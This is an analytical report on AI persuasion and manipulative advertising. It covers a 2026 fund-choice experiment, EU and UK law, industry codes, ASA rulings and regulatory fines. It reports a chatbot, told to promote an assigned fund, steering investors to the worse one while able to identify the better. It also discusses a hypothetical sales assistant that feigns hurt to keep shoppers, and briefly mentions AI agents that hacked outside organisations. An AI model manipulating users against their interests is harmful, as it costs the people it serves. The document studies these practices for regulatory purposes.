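People can reasonably disagree about which T-shirt or novel is best, so it is hard to tell whether an assistant harmed them by changing their choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering people two investment funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money.

Each participant at the University of Bayreuth's online experiment first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Both funds tracked the same imaginary share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. The value at the end was

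(x − β)(1 − α) × G

where x is the amount invested each period, β the fee per payment, α the share taken at the end, and G the index's growth over the six periods. Because G is the same for both funds, the better one stays better whether the market rises or falls.

Someone who invested 100 units would end up with (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 times G in fund A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 times G in fund B. For someone who invested 40 units, the figures are 34.58 and 32.98. Fund A is therefore better below about 66.7 units, and fund B is better above that. Participants learned the exact fees only after they had decided how much to invest, so advice could influence only their choice of fund.

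The researchers ran the experiment in April and May 2026 with 3,700 people, including 300 who chose without advice and 600 in each main group with an adviser. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote a randomly chosen fund, but suggested no arguments or sales tactics. In a separate check without instructions to promote anything, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time, so it was able to detect when it was recommending the wrong one.

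In one group, the chatbot appeared only as an AI adviser. In another, it appeared as an adviser from the investor's bank, and investors learned that another participant was playing the bank, whose bonus depended on which fund the investor chose. The human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor picked the fund they promoted. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
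|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary human advisers, by 9.9 points when both promoted the better fund and by 13.6 points when both promoted the worse one. Financial professionals came closer to matching the chatbots. Only 200 investors dealt with professionals, and the chatbots' lead over them when promoting the worse fund was not statistically significant.

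Chatbots could mislead people who would have chosen well by themselves. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. This group had higher financial literacy on average, though some may have used a simple rule, such as choosing the lower percentage fee, that happened to give them the right answer. Among people who invested less, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and a chatbot promoting the better fund raised that to at least 74%.

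Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. This agrees with the book-choice experiments, but investors knew only that the bank might gain from their choice, not which fund would earn it the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct. Also, only one of the two chatbots claimed to come from a bank. Some people may have trusted it more for that reason, which would hide any effect of the warning.

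Greubel and colleagues examined the transcripts to find out why the chatbot had an advantage. Most conversations with either kind of adviser contained a single message from the investor, and both kinds of adviser talked mainly about fees. When GPT-5 mini rated each transcript for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, the AI advice scored 6.22 on average and the human advice 4.73, and this difference accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. These ratings could be biased because the model was rating its own advice, but Claude Haiku 4.5, another company's model, gave similar ratings. This makes the finding more believable, but it explains little to say that the chatbot persuaded more people because its advice was more persuasive.

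The biggest limit is that the stakes were small. Given the fees and the index's average growth, someone who invested everything would have lost only about 6 pence by picking the worse fund. People may be more careful with a pension, but real fees are often harder to compare, they add up over decades, and a real customer may not discover the loss for years. Satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem, since investors still rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

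The researchers' most useful proposal is to screen for such recommendations. A firm would have to record a reason specific to the customer before recommending a product when an equivalent one would leave that customer at least as well off in every outcome and better off in some. The screen would work for index funds and perhaps for simple loans, but not for choosing between a firmer mattress and a cheaper one.

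### Two thousand extra sales

Most ads influence people far less than the fund chatbot did. Suppose a million people see an ordinary ad for a candle and 2.0% of them buy one. If an AI-written version raises that to 2.2%, the shop sells 2,000 more candles. At €10 profit each, that earns it an extra €20,000. Yet each person's chance of buying has risen by only 0.2 percentage points, so if the new ad puts nobody off, it changes the decision of one person in 500.

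A test based on individual decisions misses this kind of influence. The typical person buys no candle after seeing either ad, so a judge who pictures one average consumer may see no distortion. Of the 22,000 people who bought a candle, 20,000 would have done so anyway. The shop can be confident that the new wording changed about 2,000 people's minds, but the chance that it made the difference for any one buyer is about 9%, so no single buyer could show that it probably changed hers.

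The shop can also detect the effect far more easily than an outside researcher can. With a million people seeing each version, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% stands out clearly from chance. A researcher would need roughly 80,000 people per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion involve a few hundred or a few thousand people, so they can detect large effects like the fund chatbot's but would usually miss a small effect that is worth a lot of money to an advertiser.

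The directive is somewhat more flexible than this suggests. An authority need only show that a distortion is likely, and the distorted decision need not be a purchase. The authority could also argue that a practice which reliably changes 2,000 decisions is likely to distort behaviour, whatever the typical person does. But Compass Banca makes that argument harder, because it ties the distortion to the consent of a reasonably careful person in a specific situation. The fund chatbot would be a much easier case. Most investors chose the better fund without advice and the worse one after talking to a chatbot that promoted it, so even the average investor would have changed her decision.

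### Why a large effect is not proof of manipulation

Lawmakers couldn't deal with small effects by treating any ad that raises sales by more than, say, a fifth as manipulative, because ads can have large effects without manipulating anyone. In the fund experiment, the same chatbot had large effects in both directions, and the people it helped had no reason to complain. An honest ad can also have a huge effect if it tells people something they need to know, for example that a car seat they own is unsafe and the maker will replace it free of charge.

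A shop that advertises a false midnight deadline has lied even if the deadline persuades only one person in 500, or nobody. Effect size shows how much an influence matters, which helps an authority decide which cases to take on or how large a fine should be. But whether the influence was manipulative depends on how it worked.

Even good results don't show that the method was acceptable. The fund chatbot promoted whichever fund the researchers had assigned, so investors who got the better fund were lucky. Klenk would probably call the chatbot's influence manipulative whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one, because it was told to promote that fund regardless of the reasons for choosing it. A regulator concerned with losses would act only when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

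The general clause requires a breach of professional diligence as well as a sufficiently large effect. Article 10(1) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act is less clear about whether manipulation must have a material effect. In the wording quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would forbid interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is one way of distorting behaviour, so an authority might still have to show a material effect. If courts treat manipulation as a separate ground, using a manipulative method could be enough for a breach. The quoted passage also omits "average" before "consumers", which might make it easier to protect people who react unusually strongly to an ad written for them.

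### The five test ads under the general clause

The shoe ad is fair even if the line about group runs doubles sales to outgoing men, because the line is true and a careful shop may choose which true things to mention. The unlabelled recommendation is unfair because it misleads the man about whose advice he is getting, so an authority does not need the general clause to find it unfair.

For the labelled sales assistant, the distortion may be easier to prove than the breach of diligence. Experiments with books and funds suggest that an assistant instructed to promote particular products can shift a large share of choices. The shop's best defence is that it told customers to expect a sales pitch. That defence weakens if the assistant presents its comparison as neutral, or if it recommends a mattress identical to a cheaper one on the same site.

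A comparison with other products could also decide the case of the loan ad. If the lender offers a cheaper loan on otherwise identical terms, and its system steers the woman to the expensive one because that loan earns more, she is in much the same position as the investor in the worse fund. If the expensive loan is the only one she can get, the authority has to argue about whether she should have borrowed at all, which is much harder to establish.

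The pleading assistant probably breaches professional diligence, since pretending to be hurt is hardly honest market practice. Whether it materially distorts behaviour depends on whether the court considers one average shopper or the shop's total sales. A judge would probably conclude that the average shopper closes the window, but might find from the sales records that the plea sells a few thousand extra candles a year.

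## What the advertising industry's own codes forbid

An authority that relies on the EU's general clause has to show what honest market practice requires, and the advertising industry has set out its own view in its codes. These forbid exploiting people's misfortune and taking advantage of their trust, and a self-regulator can apply them without showing that an ad changed anyone's decision. They are therefore among the broadest rules against manipulative advertising. In recent cases about AI ads, however, self-regulators have mostly acted against false claims and sexualised images.

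### How self-regulation works

In the UK, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP) write the codes and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies them. A small levy on advertising spending pays for the system. Anyone can complain for free. The ASA asks the advertiser for a response and evidence, then publishes a ruling. If it upholds the complaint, it normally says that the ad must not appear again in the same form.

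Most advertisers comply, because a critical ruling is embarrassing and publishers can refuse their ads. The ASA also lists non-compliant advertisers on its website and refers some of them to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service. Bad publicity has little effect on an advertiser nobody can identify. An online boot seller, discussed below, never replied when the ASA investigated it, and the ruling names it only as "Person(s) Unknown".

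The US National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, checks whether national ads are truthful and accurate. Competitors bring most of its cases. Companies take part voluntarily, but if one refuses, the division can refer it to the FTC. This system suits a dispute over whose phone battery lasts longer, but it is less useful against an accurate ad that exploits someone's debts, especially since competitors may never see the ad.

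The Advertising Standards Council of India (ASCI) also handles complaints under its own code. India's cable television rules forbid ads that breach that code, so ASCI's decisions have some legal force on television.

### What the international code forbids

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) has published an advertising code since 1937. Several articles in the current edition, the *Advertising and Marketing Communications Code* (2024), deal with manipulation, though not under that name.

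Under Article 2, ads should not, "without justifiable reason, play on fear or exploit misfortune or suffering". Article 4 forbids taking advantage of consumers' trust, inexperience or limited understanding, and using high-pressure tactics that could amount to harassment or "hamper consumer choice". It also requires advertisers to give people the relevant facts when they can properly consider them.

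Article 7 requires ads to be easy to identify and any label to be clear and close to the message. The unlabelled mattress recommendation breaks this rule. Article 4 could matter more for the labelled sales assistant. If a shopper has confided in the assistant for two years, its slanted descriptions of rival mattresses may take advantage of her trust even when the label is clear.

The code has stricter rules for children (aged 12 and under) and teenagers. Ads should not exploit children's credulity or teenagers' inexperience, or "strain their sense of loyalty". This last rule fits the case of a shop's chatbot that pleads with a child to stay, since a child who has made friends with the chatbot may feel disloyal about leaving.

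Self-regulators judge an ad by its likely impact on a reasonable consumer, taking into account the group it targets. This resembles the legal test, except that an ad can breach the code even if it is unlikely to change the consumer's decision. In other respects, the law is stricter than the code.

| ICC code | Nearest EU law | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No exploiting misfortune | Rules on aggressive selling, and Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act | The law also requires a distorted decision, and the AI Act requires significant harm |
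| No high-pressure tactics | Rules on aggressive selling | The law requires a significant effect on freedom of choice |
| Ads must be easy to identify | Rules on misleading omissions | The law usually requires a likely effect on a decision |
| Consent for ads that use sensitive data from tracking | Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Online platforms may not show such ads even with consent |
| Parental consent for ads that use tracking to target children | Digital Services Act, Article 28(2) | Online platforms may not show minors ads based on profiling, and this includes teenagers |

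The code's broadest rules are also its vaguest. It doesn't explain what counts as a justifiable reason for playing on fear or using suffering, though most people would say that a burglar alarm ad and a famine appeal each have one. Vagueness is easier to accept in a code than in the AI Act, because an advertiser who guesses wrong has to withdraw an ad rather than pay a large fine.

The UK code for non-broadcast ads similarly requires a sense of responsibility to consumers and society, and forbids causing fear or distress without a justifiable reason. It is more specific about risky products. For instance, gambling ads must not present gambling as an escape from personal problems. In August 2026 the ASA upheld a case on this ground against five television, video-on-demand and radio ads for the betting app Midnite, according to the ASA's *Latest news*. The ASA's summary mentions no false claim.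 The case is the closest recent example of a ruling against manipulation, although nothing suggests that AI wrote the ads.

### The shoe ad and the loan ad under the code

The shoe ad complies with the ICC code because it is labelled, is true, and pressures no one. If the shop learned about the man from his browsing on other companies' websites, the code also requires it to tell him about the tracking and let him refuse it.

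The loan ad could break Article 2, because falling behind on the rent is a misfortune. Nobody would have to prove that the woman would otherwise have turned the loan down, or that it was likely to cause her significant harm. The lender could reply that lending to people who need money is its business, and that it gave the correct interest rate. A self-regulator would have to decide whether the ad served her need or exploited it. The ad would also conflict with Article 4 if its emphasis on speed made it hard to consider the cost properly.

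The code's rules on data would help her less. They apply to tracking across unrelated websites and do not cover ads based on the page someone is viewing or what they have just searched for. Asking a chatbot about rent looks much like a search. The rule on sensitive data depends on each country's legal definition, which in the EU does not include debt.

A self-regulator that followed the ICC code could reasonably uphold a complaint about the loan ad. The US division would probably find nothing wrong if the ad's overall impression was accurate.

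### Codes that treat AI like any other tool

The ICC code makes advertisers responsible for whatever their AI tools produce. It also gives AI developers and advertising platforms a share of responsibility that depends on their role, knowledge and control. This division is fairer than terms like OpenAI's, which make the advertiser responsible for every ad.

The ICC's *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026), a guide to applying the code, says that using AI does not in itself require disclosure. A disclaimer may be necessary if people would otherwise be misled, for example by an AI-generated dentist who appears to endorse a product. According to the guide, advertisers should consider vulnerable audiences, such as children and the elderly, but mainly to avoid misleading them. The guide does not cover AI in customer service, where shops' AI sales assistants often operate.

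The UK codes contain no rules specific to AI. In *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, the ASA asks advertisers to consider whether people would be misled if they didn't know AI had been used, and whether a disclosure would clarify the ad's message or contradict it. A generated picture that exaggerates what a face cream does is still misleading if the ad discloses the use of AI.

ASCI's *Draft Guidelines for Responsible Labelling of Synthetically Generated Content in Advertising* (2026) sort ads into three levels of risk. Fake testimonials and AI-generated doctors break the code even with a label. Synthetic influencers and paid product suggestions made with AI need a label, and the suggestions must carry the words "sponsored by". AI-written advertising copy needs no label. Under the draft, AI use is harmful when it "exploits vulnerable populations", but none of the examples of prohibited ads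 illustrates this. The draft therefore gives an Indian lender little guidance on whether the loan ad is acceptable.

### The argument about AI labels

The industry defends technology-neutral codes on the grounds that people object to being deceived or harmed, whatever tool the advertiser used. An advertising lawyer makes this argument in the IPA's *From mellotrons to marketing* and concludes that the UK codes already contain the essentials. Neutral rules also last longer, since a rule written for the image generators of 2023 might not have covered the video tools of 2026.

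The case against labelling every AI ad is partly practical. In *AI in Advertising*, a paper for the self-regulators' international association, ICAS, Sidley (2025) asks whether an ad needs a label if AI made 49% of it or only helped to plan it. Producers may not know which features of their editing software use AI, and small agencies would struggle to keep track. Labels could also lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is genuine, an "implied truth effect" that speakers discussed at a 2025 conference in India, as reported in Manifest Media's *Labelling every AI-generated ad risks disclosure fatigue* (2025).

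Advertisers have a commercial reason to resist labels too. In August 2026 the IAB (2026), a US trade association for digital advertising, updated its voluntary framework, which requires labels for some uses of AI but not others. According to Rijo (2026), the framework cites an NYU study in which AI labels cut ad click-through by 31.5%. But Sidley cites a 2024 study by Yahoo and the advertising group Publicis Media in which people who noticed an AI disclosure rated the ad as 73% more trustworthy. Clicks and ratings measure different things, and Yahoo sells advertising, so neither figure settles whether labels are good for business.

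Critics can argue that if people are much less likely to click once they know AI was used, the information matters to them, and hiding it looks like the kind of omission that consumer law treats as material. People may also want to know for reasons unrelated to deception, such as a preference for human craftsmanship. The industry could answer that many people distrust the word "AI", and that an accurate picture of a shoe doesn't become misleading because software drew it.

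The industry has the better argument about blanket labels, at least for preventing manipulation, because a note saying "written by AI" would not help the woman who sees the loan ad. But the codes may still need changes, because generative AI can do things their writers did not have to consider. Sidley recommends identifying these new abilities, including real-time targeting that improves itself, and checking whether the existing codes cover them. He also suggests clear limits on targeting people by their finances or emotional state, whether a company collected that information or inferred it. Such limits would be a much better response to the loan ad than a label.

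Sidley doubts that a clear line separates persuasion from manipulation. A self-regulator can work without one because it decides case by case and could start with the worst ads.

### What the ASA has ruled against

Several recent ASA rulings concern ads made with AI. One involved a boot seller whose ad showed an AI-generated craftsman called Henry, whose business was supposedly closing down. The story is arguably manipulative, because it invites shoppers to feel sorry for Henry and buy his last boots. Osborne Clarke explains that the ASA instead treated the ad as a matter of fact. It ruled against the claims that Henry made the boots by hand, that the business was closing and that the boots had a lifetime guarantee, and against the ad's failure to identify the seller.

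In March 2026 the ASA upheld 22 complaints about an ad for a robot puppy called WiggyDog, according to Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*. The ASA found the ad misleading because the video seemed to show real or AI-generated puppies instead of the toy, and the seller could not demonstrate that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog.

Other rulings did not depend on a false claim. Gordons' *ASA ruling on mobile app* (2026) describes an ad for SoulTalk, a chat app, that displayed "AI assistant wants to send you a photo" above buttons marked "accept" and "decline". The ASA ruled against the ad because its AI-generated images objectified women, although the fake request could also trick someone into tapping. The ASA also acted against an ad that implied users of an AI editing app could remove a woman's clothing. The app did not allow this, but according to Lewis Silkin (2026) the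 ASA objected that the ad presented the woman as a sexual object and condoned altering women's bodies without their consent.

In September 2026, the ASA banned a TikTok ad for Midnite with an AI-generated man who looked under 25, the minimum age for people featured prominently in UK gambling ads. The marketing company that made the ad argued that he had no age because he wasn't real. The ASA looked instead at his "casual and youthful presentation" (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character*). A self-regulator could apply the same reasoning to the pleading assistant, judging its plea by how it comes across to a shopper without deciding whether software can have feelings.

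None of these rulings on AI-made ads was based on manipulation as a separate wrong. One reason may be that a false claim is easier to prove than manipulation. If the ASA can ask a seller for evidence that Henry exists, it doesn't need to decide how much pity an ad is allowed to provoke. That approach fails when an advertiser manipulates people with true statements.

The ASA holds advertisers primarily responsible for their ads, even when automated tools produce or target them. In 2023 it ruled against the underwear brand Stripe & Stare over a sexualised image in an ad produced with Google's automated tools, and its June 2026 guidance, *AI and Deepfakes*, uses the case to illustrate this principle. Mondaq reports that the ASA took the same position in a later ruling against the clothing brand Superdry over an environmental claim, although Google's software had chosen the audience and the web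 page the ad led to.

### Sixty million ads a year

The ASA now looks for problems itself as well as responding to complaints. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites. The ASA says AI models pick out ads on a chosen topic and flag possible breaches, and staff then decide whether to act. The system processed 28 million ads in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025. Proactive work took up 45% of the ASA's regulatory resources by the end of 2025, up from 5% in 2012, according to RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report*.

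More scanning has not led to more corrections. In 2024 advertisers changed or withdrew 33,903 ads after the ASA's work, and the system had found 94% of them, according to Decision Marketing's *ASA AI tool kept tabs on 28m online ads in 12 months*. The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* gives 22,383 for the following year, about a third fewer, although the system had scanned twice as many ads. Advertisers may be behaving better, or the ASA may have looked at topics with fewer breaches, but we can't tell which from the totals.

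Monitoring works well when the words of an ad reveal the problem. Foot Anstey's *Marketing Matters* (2026) reports that the ASA studied about 7 million ads and found that around 1% made an environmental claim. About three-quarters of those claims were absolute, such as "sustainable", and software can search for words like these. But "cash in your account tonight" may be harmless to some readers and exploitative to others, which software can't detect from the ad alone.

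### When only one person sees the ad

A ruling normally concerns a fixed ad that many people could have seen. Suppose one viewer in 50,000 complains. If 1.1 million people see the same ad, the ASA receives 22 complaints about it, as many as it received about WiggyDog. If each person sees a different ad, the 22 complaints are about 22 different ads, and the ASA may not realise that the same system produced them all.

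The complaint is also harder to make. A screenshot of the loan ad looks like any other loan ad. Even if the woman noticed the connection between the ad and her conversation about rent, she would have to hand over that conversation to show that the ad exploited her situation. The ASA would then ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender may have no record of the conversation or even of the ad.

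An order not to show the ad again in the same form would have no effect, because the system would not repeat it word for word. The ASA would need to rule on the system's instructions, for example by telling the lender not to use signs of debt when writing ads. The ASA already gives some orders about future advertising, as when it told Superdry to make the basis of its future environmental claims clear.

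Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026) describes an Instagram ad for KIND snack bars that revealed product details only after people interacted with it. The ASA upheld a complaint under the UK's restrictions on food advertising, so advertisers can't avoid the rules by hiding content until someone taps on the ad. An investigator can open every part of an ad like that, but can't read every conversation an AI sales assistant might have.

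A regulator could still test a sample of ads. In 2019 the ASA created online profiles that imitated children's browsing to see which gambling ads they would receive. It could use invented adult profiles to check whether a chatbot's loan ads play down the cost only for people in debt. Under the ICC code, AI companies should already give advertisers "reasonable transparency" about their tools. If self-regulators took that to include a record of every ad and the signals used to personalise it, they could also check what real customers were shown.

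## What regulators have punished so far

Self-regulators can tell an advertiser to withdraw an ad, but only a public authority or a court can impose a fine. Authorities have fined companies for misleading customers, making subscriptions hard to cancel and using personal data unlawfully. No authority is known to have fined anyone for manipulating a reader with an AI-written ad.

The cases below are the closest to AI-written personalised advertising. ROSCA is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, a US law on online subscriptions.

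| Ground | Company and authority | Conduct | Law | Sanction and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Cleo AI, FTC | Overstated how much cash users could get and how fast | Section 5, ROSCA | $17 million settlement, March 2025 |
| False claim | Shein, French consumer authority | Advertised false discounts | French law on misleading practices | €40 million, July 2025 |
| False claim | Cox Media Group and two partners, FTC | Sold AI ad targeting that did not exist | Section 5 | $930,000 settlement, August 2026 |
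| Hidden advertising | Doxo, FTC | Ran ads that impersonated billers | Section 5 | $2.1 million settlement, August 2026 |
| Dark pattern | Amazon, FTC | Enrolled people in Prime without consent and obstructed cancellation | Section 5, ROSCA | $2.5 billion settlement, September 2025 |
| Dark pattern | X, European Commission | Sold misleading "verified" badges and kept a poor ad archive | Digital Services Act | €120 million, December 2025 |
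| Unlawful use of data | Meta, Irish data protection regulator | Targeted ads by behaviour without a valid legal basis | GDPR | €390 million, January 2023 |
| Unlawful use of data | LinkedIn, Irish data protection regulator | The same | GDPR | €310 million, October 2024 |
| Unlawful use of data | Google, French data protection regulator | Put ads among Gmail messages, and set cookies, without valid consent | French privacy law | €325 million, September 2025 |
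| Unlawful use of data | BetterHelp, FTC | Shared therapy users' data for advertising after promising privacy | Section 5 | $7.8 million settlement, 2023 |
| Exploited vulnerability | Epic Games, Dutch consumer authority | Pressed children to buy items in the game Fortnite | Dutch law on unfair practices | €1.1 million, May 2024 |
| Manipulation as such | None found | | | |

### False claims about cash and about AI

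Cleo AI, whose app advances small sums of money, is the closest real company to the lender in the loan ad. The FTC alleged that Cleo misled people about how much cash they could get and when. In October 2026 the agency sent Cleo's customers more than $15.8 million, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026). People who need a cash advance are often short of money, but the FTC did not have to argue that Cleo exploited them, because it could challenge the company's promises. It could not make the same challenge against a lender that promises money tonight and delivers it.

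Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster, sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Cox told them that AI picked out likely buyers from conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers. Its website said, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Cox was actually reselling email lists at a large markup, and the service used no voice data.

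Under orders that the FTC (2026) finalised, Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and two marketing firms agreed to pay $25,000 each. The Desk (2026) reports that the money is meant for the businesses that bought the service. The FTC was therefore protecting advertisers, and it objected that the eavesdropping was fake. It also alleged that Cox had lied about consumers' consent, so real eavesdropping might have led to a privacy case.

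The FTC has become more reluctant to act against companies that supply AI writing tools. In September 2024 it accused Rytr of helping subscribers to deceive people, because its review generator invented specific details that users had not supplied. Some subscribers produced tens of thousands of reviews, according to the FTC's case summary. That December, a final order barred Rytr from selling a review generator for 20 years. The FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025, its first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

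The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception:

- It gives them deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC decided that none of these fitted Rytr and faulted the original complaint for not alleging that anyone had published the reviews. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, had argued in his dissent that the theory against Rytr would also apply to people who make pencils and printers.

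An advertising platform is more responsible for a deceptive ad than a pencil maker is for what someone writes. If the platform's software writes a false midnight deadline, shows it to shoppers and counts the sales, the platform has produced the deceptive material and knows that it ran. The platform could still reply that only the retailer knew when the sale ended. The Rytr order doesn't settle whether that defence would succeed, because Rytr sold a writing tool and did not show the results to shoppers.

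### Ads in disguise

Doxo, an online bill payment service, settled claims that it had misled people about fees and used ads to impersonate the companies they owed. Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees* reports that a federal judge had already ruled partly in the FTC's favour. The ads misled people about who was speaking, as the unlabelled mattress recommendation does.

A search of US sources in early December 2026 found no case about advertising inside a chatbot's answers. The FTC may be moving towards one. In July 2026 it proposed treating undisclosed steering of AI answers as deception, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), which opposes the plan. The FTC could probably already act against an unlabelled recommendation under its existing policy on disguised ads.

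The FTC (2026) is also considering whether to extend its impersonation rule to platforms that promote such scams. It opened a consultation in September 2026, an early step towards a rule. In its notice, the FTC observes that platforms earn money by optimising other companies' ads whether or not those companies are genuine, according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). A rule based on that observation would give platforms their own duties, regardless of their contracts with advertisers.

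### Subscription buttons and countdown timers

Amazon's settlement is by far the largest in the table. The FTC alleged that the company enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent, and knowingly made it hard to cancel. Amazon agreed to a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people, an average of about $43 each. A loss of that size would rarely count as significant harm under the AI Act's ban, but American law allowed the FTC to add the losses together.

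Ferguson called Amazon's methods traps "designed to manipulate consumers", but the legal grounds were the FTC Act, which covers deceptive design, and ROSCA, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. Amazon and the two executives named in the suit admitted no guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

The settlement bars Amazon from offering a button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". People who pressed it did decline Prime, so the objection must be to the wording. This gives some support to treating the pleading AI assistant's words as part of the shop's interface, although a settlement binds only the companies that sign it.

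The European Commission's fine on X was the first under the Digital Services Act. X's blue badges had once shown that it had verified an account holder's identity, but X began selling them, which the Commission considered deceptive design.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. It opened its first eight investigations under this power in November 2025. They concerned practices such as hidden fees and pre-selected extras. The investigation into Wayfair, a furniture seller, concerned whether its time-limited sales ended when the company said they would. The authority could investigate a false deadline generated by AI in the same way.

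### Unlawful data and vulnerable people

Data protection regulators have imposed some of Europe's largest fines over personalised advertising. They fined Meta and LinkedIn for analysing people's behaviour without a valid legal basis, regardless of whether the resulting ads were honest or useful. The French decision on Gmail concerned the placement of ads among people's own messages. A chatbot that puts ads among its replies does something similar, but the decision relied partly on email marketing rules, which may not cover chatbots.

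We know more about the data leaving AI assistants than about its use in ads. In May 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks in Spain tested nine assistants by asking them about a medical condition. All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside firms. 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active even after the researchers rejected optional cookies (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*).

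For these figures, the researchers counted Google's own advertising and analytics services as third parties, even in Google's assistant. They could not see whether anyone used the data to choose an ad. Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review, but the report mentions no sanction.

BetterHelp came close to targeting a weakness by telling advertising platforms which people had sought therapy, but the FTC's case rested largely on the company's broken privacy promises. The Dutch authority went further in the Fortnite case and found that Epic Games had exploited children's vulnerability with prompts such as "Get it now" and with countdown timers, some of them false. Epic disputed the decision. Children are the easiest vulnerable group to protect because consumer law already lists age as a source of vulnerability and the blacklist forbids direct appeals to children to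 buy, but neither provision helps an adult who is behind on rent.

American regulators have reason to be cautious about restricting advertising. Techdirt recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limiting television ads for sugary foods during children's programmes. *The Washington Post* mocked the proposal, saying it would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress reduced the FTC's powers.

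### Why there is no known Article 5 case

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no action under Article 5 of the AI Act over advertising. One search cannot rule out a case, especially since authorities publish in many languages and often keep open investigations confidential. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Act's first enforcement test as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

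The simplest explanation is that the law is new. The ban began to apply in February 2025, but authorities could not issue fines under it until that August. Amazon settled two years and three months after the FTC sued, and more than four years after campaigners highlighted its methods, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). An Article 5 case that began in August 2025 would end in November 2027 if it took as long as the FTC's lawsuit. ChatGPT started tailoring ad wording to conversations only in late October 2026.

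Enforcement bodies are still getting organised too. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to inspect and restrict the most capable general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's new powers are separate from the ban on manipulation, which national authorities enforce.

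In October the procedure for fines by the Commission's AI Office was still a draft. It would let each of six kinds of investigative step restart a five-year time limit, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Slow investigations would therefore be more likely to end in a fine.

Another possibility is that there is little to punish. The companies behind the large chatbots have mostly labelled their ads and kept them out of the chatbots' answers. But a lack of cases is weak evidence of good behaviour when offenders are hard to catch. Suppose that ten companies run manipulative ad systems and that an authority has a 1% chance of catching each. The chance that it catches none of them is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

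Cases are also easier for authorities to prove under older rules. If an ad is false, a regulator need not show that it impaired anyone's ability to decide or caused significant harm. Regulators can lose when they make more ambitious claims. Italy's competition authority fined Facebook €10 million in 2018, half for misleading users about the commercial use of their data and half for an aggressive practice. A court upheld the fine for misleading users but struck down the other.

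The law is recent enough to explain the lack of cases so far, but that explanation will weaken each year. The availability of older rules does not explain why there are no cases about ads that are true and labelled but exploit someone's situation, because those rules fit such ads badly. If authorities still have no such case in 2028 or 2029, the difficulty of proving one will be a more likely reason.

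### What an investigator has to find out

To show that the loan ad exploited the woman's situation, an investigator needs four kinds of record:

- the exact ad she saw, including the size of the word "tonight" and anything the system placed around it
- the data used to choose and write it, such as her messages about rent
- the instructions the model received from the lender and from the platform
- the reward the system optimised, such as clicks, completed applications or the lender's profit.

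The data, the instructions and the reward can each change the conclusion. Without the data, the ad might have reached her by chance. The instructions could show that the lender asked for copy aimed at desperate people, or that it forbade this. Even if both companies gave careful instructions, a reward based only on completed loans could explain why the system learned to play down the cost.

No single party holds all four. The woman may have a screenshot, the lender has its own instructions, and the platform has most of the rest. In the Amazon case, the FTC could quote employees who called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world". When software finds a sales tactic by trial and error, there may be no such remark to quote, because nobody discussed the tactic. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but most advertising systems are not classed as high-risk.

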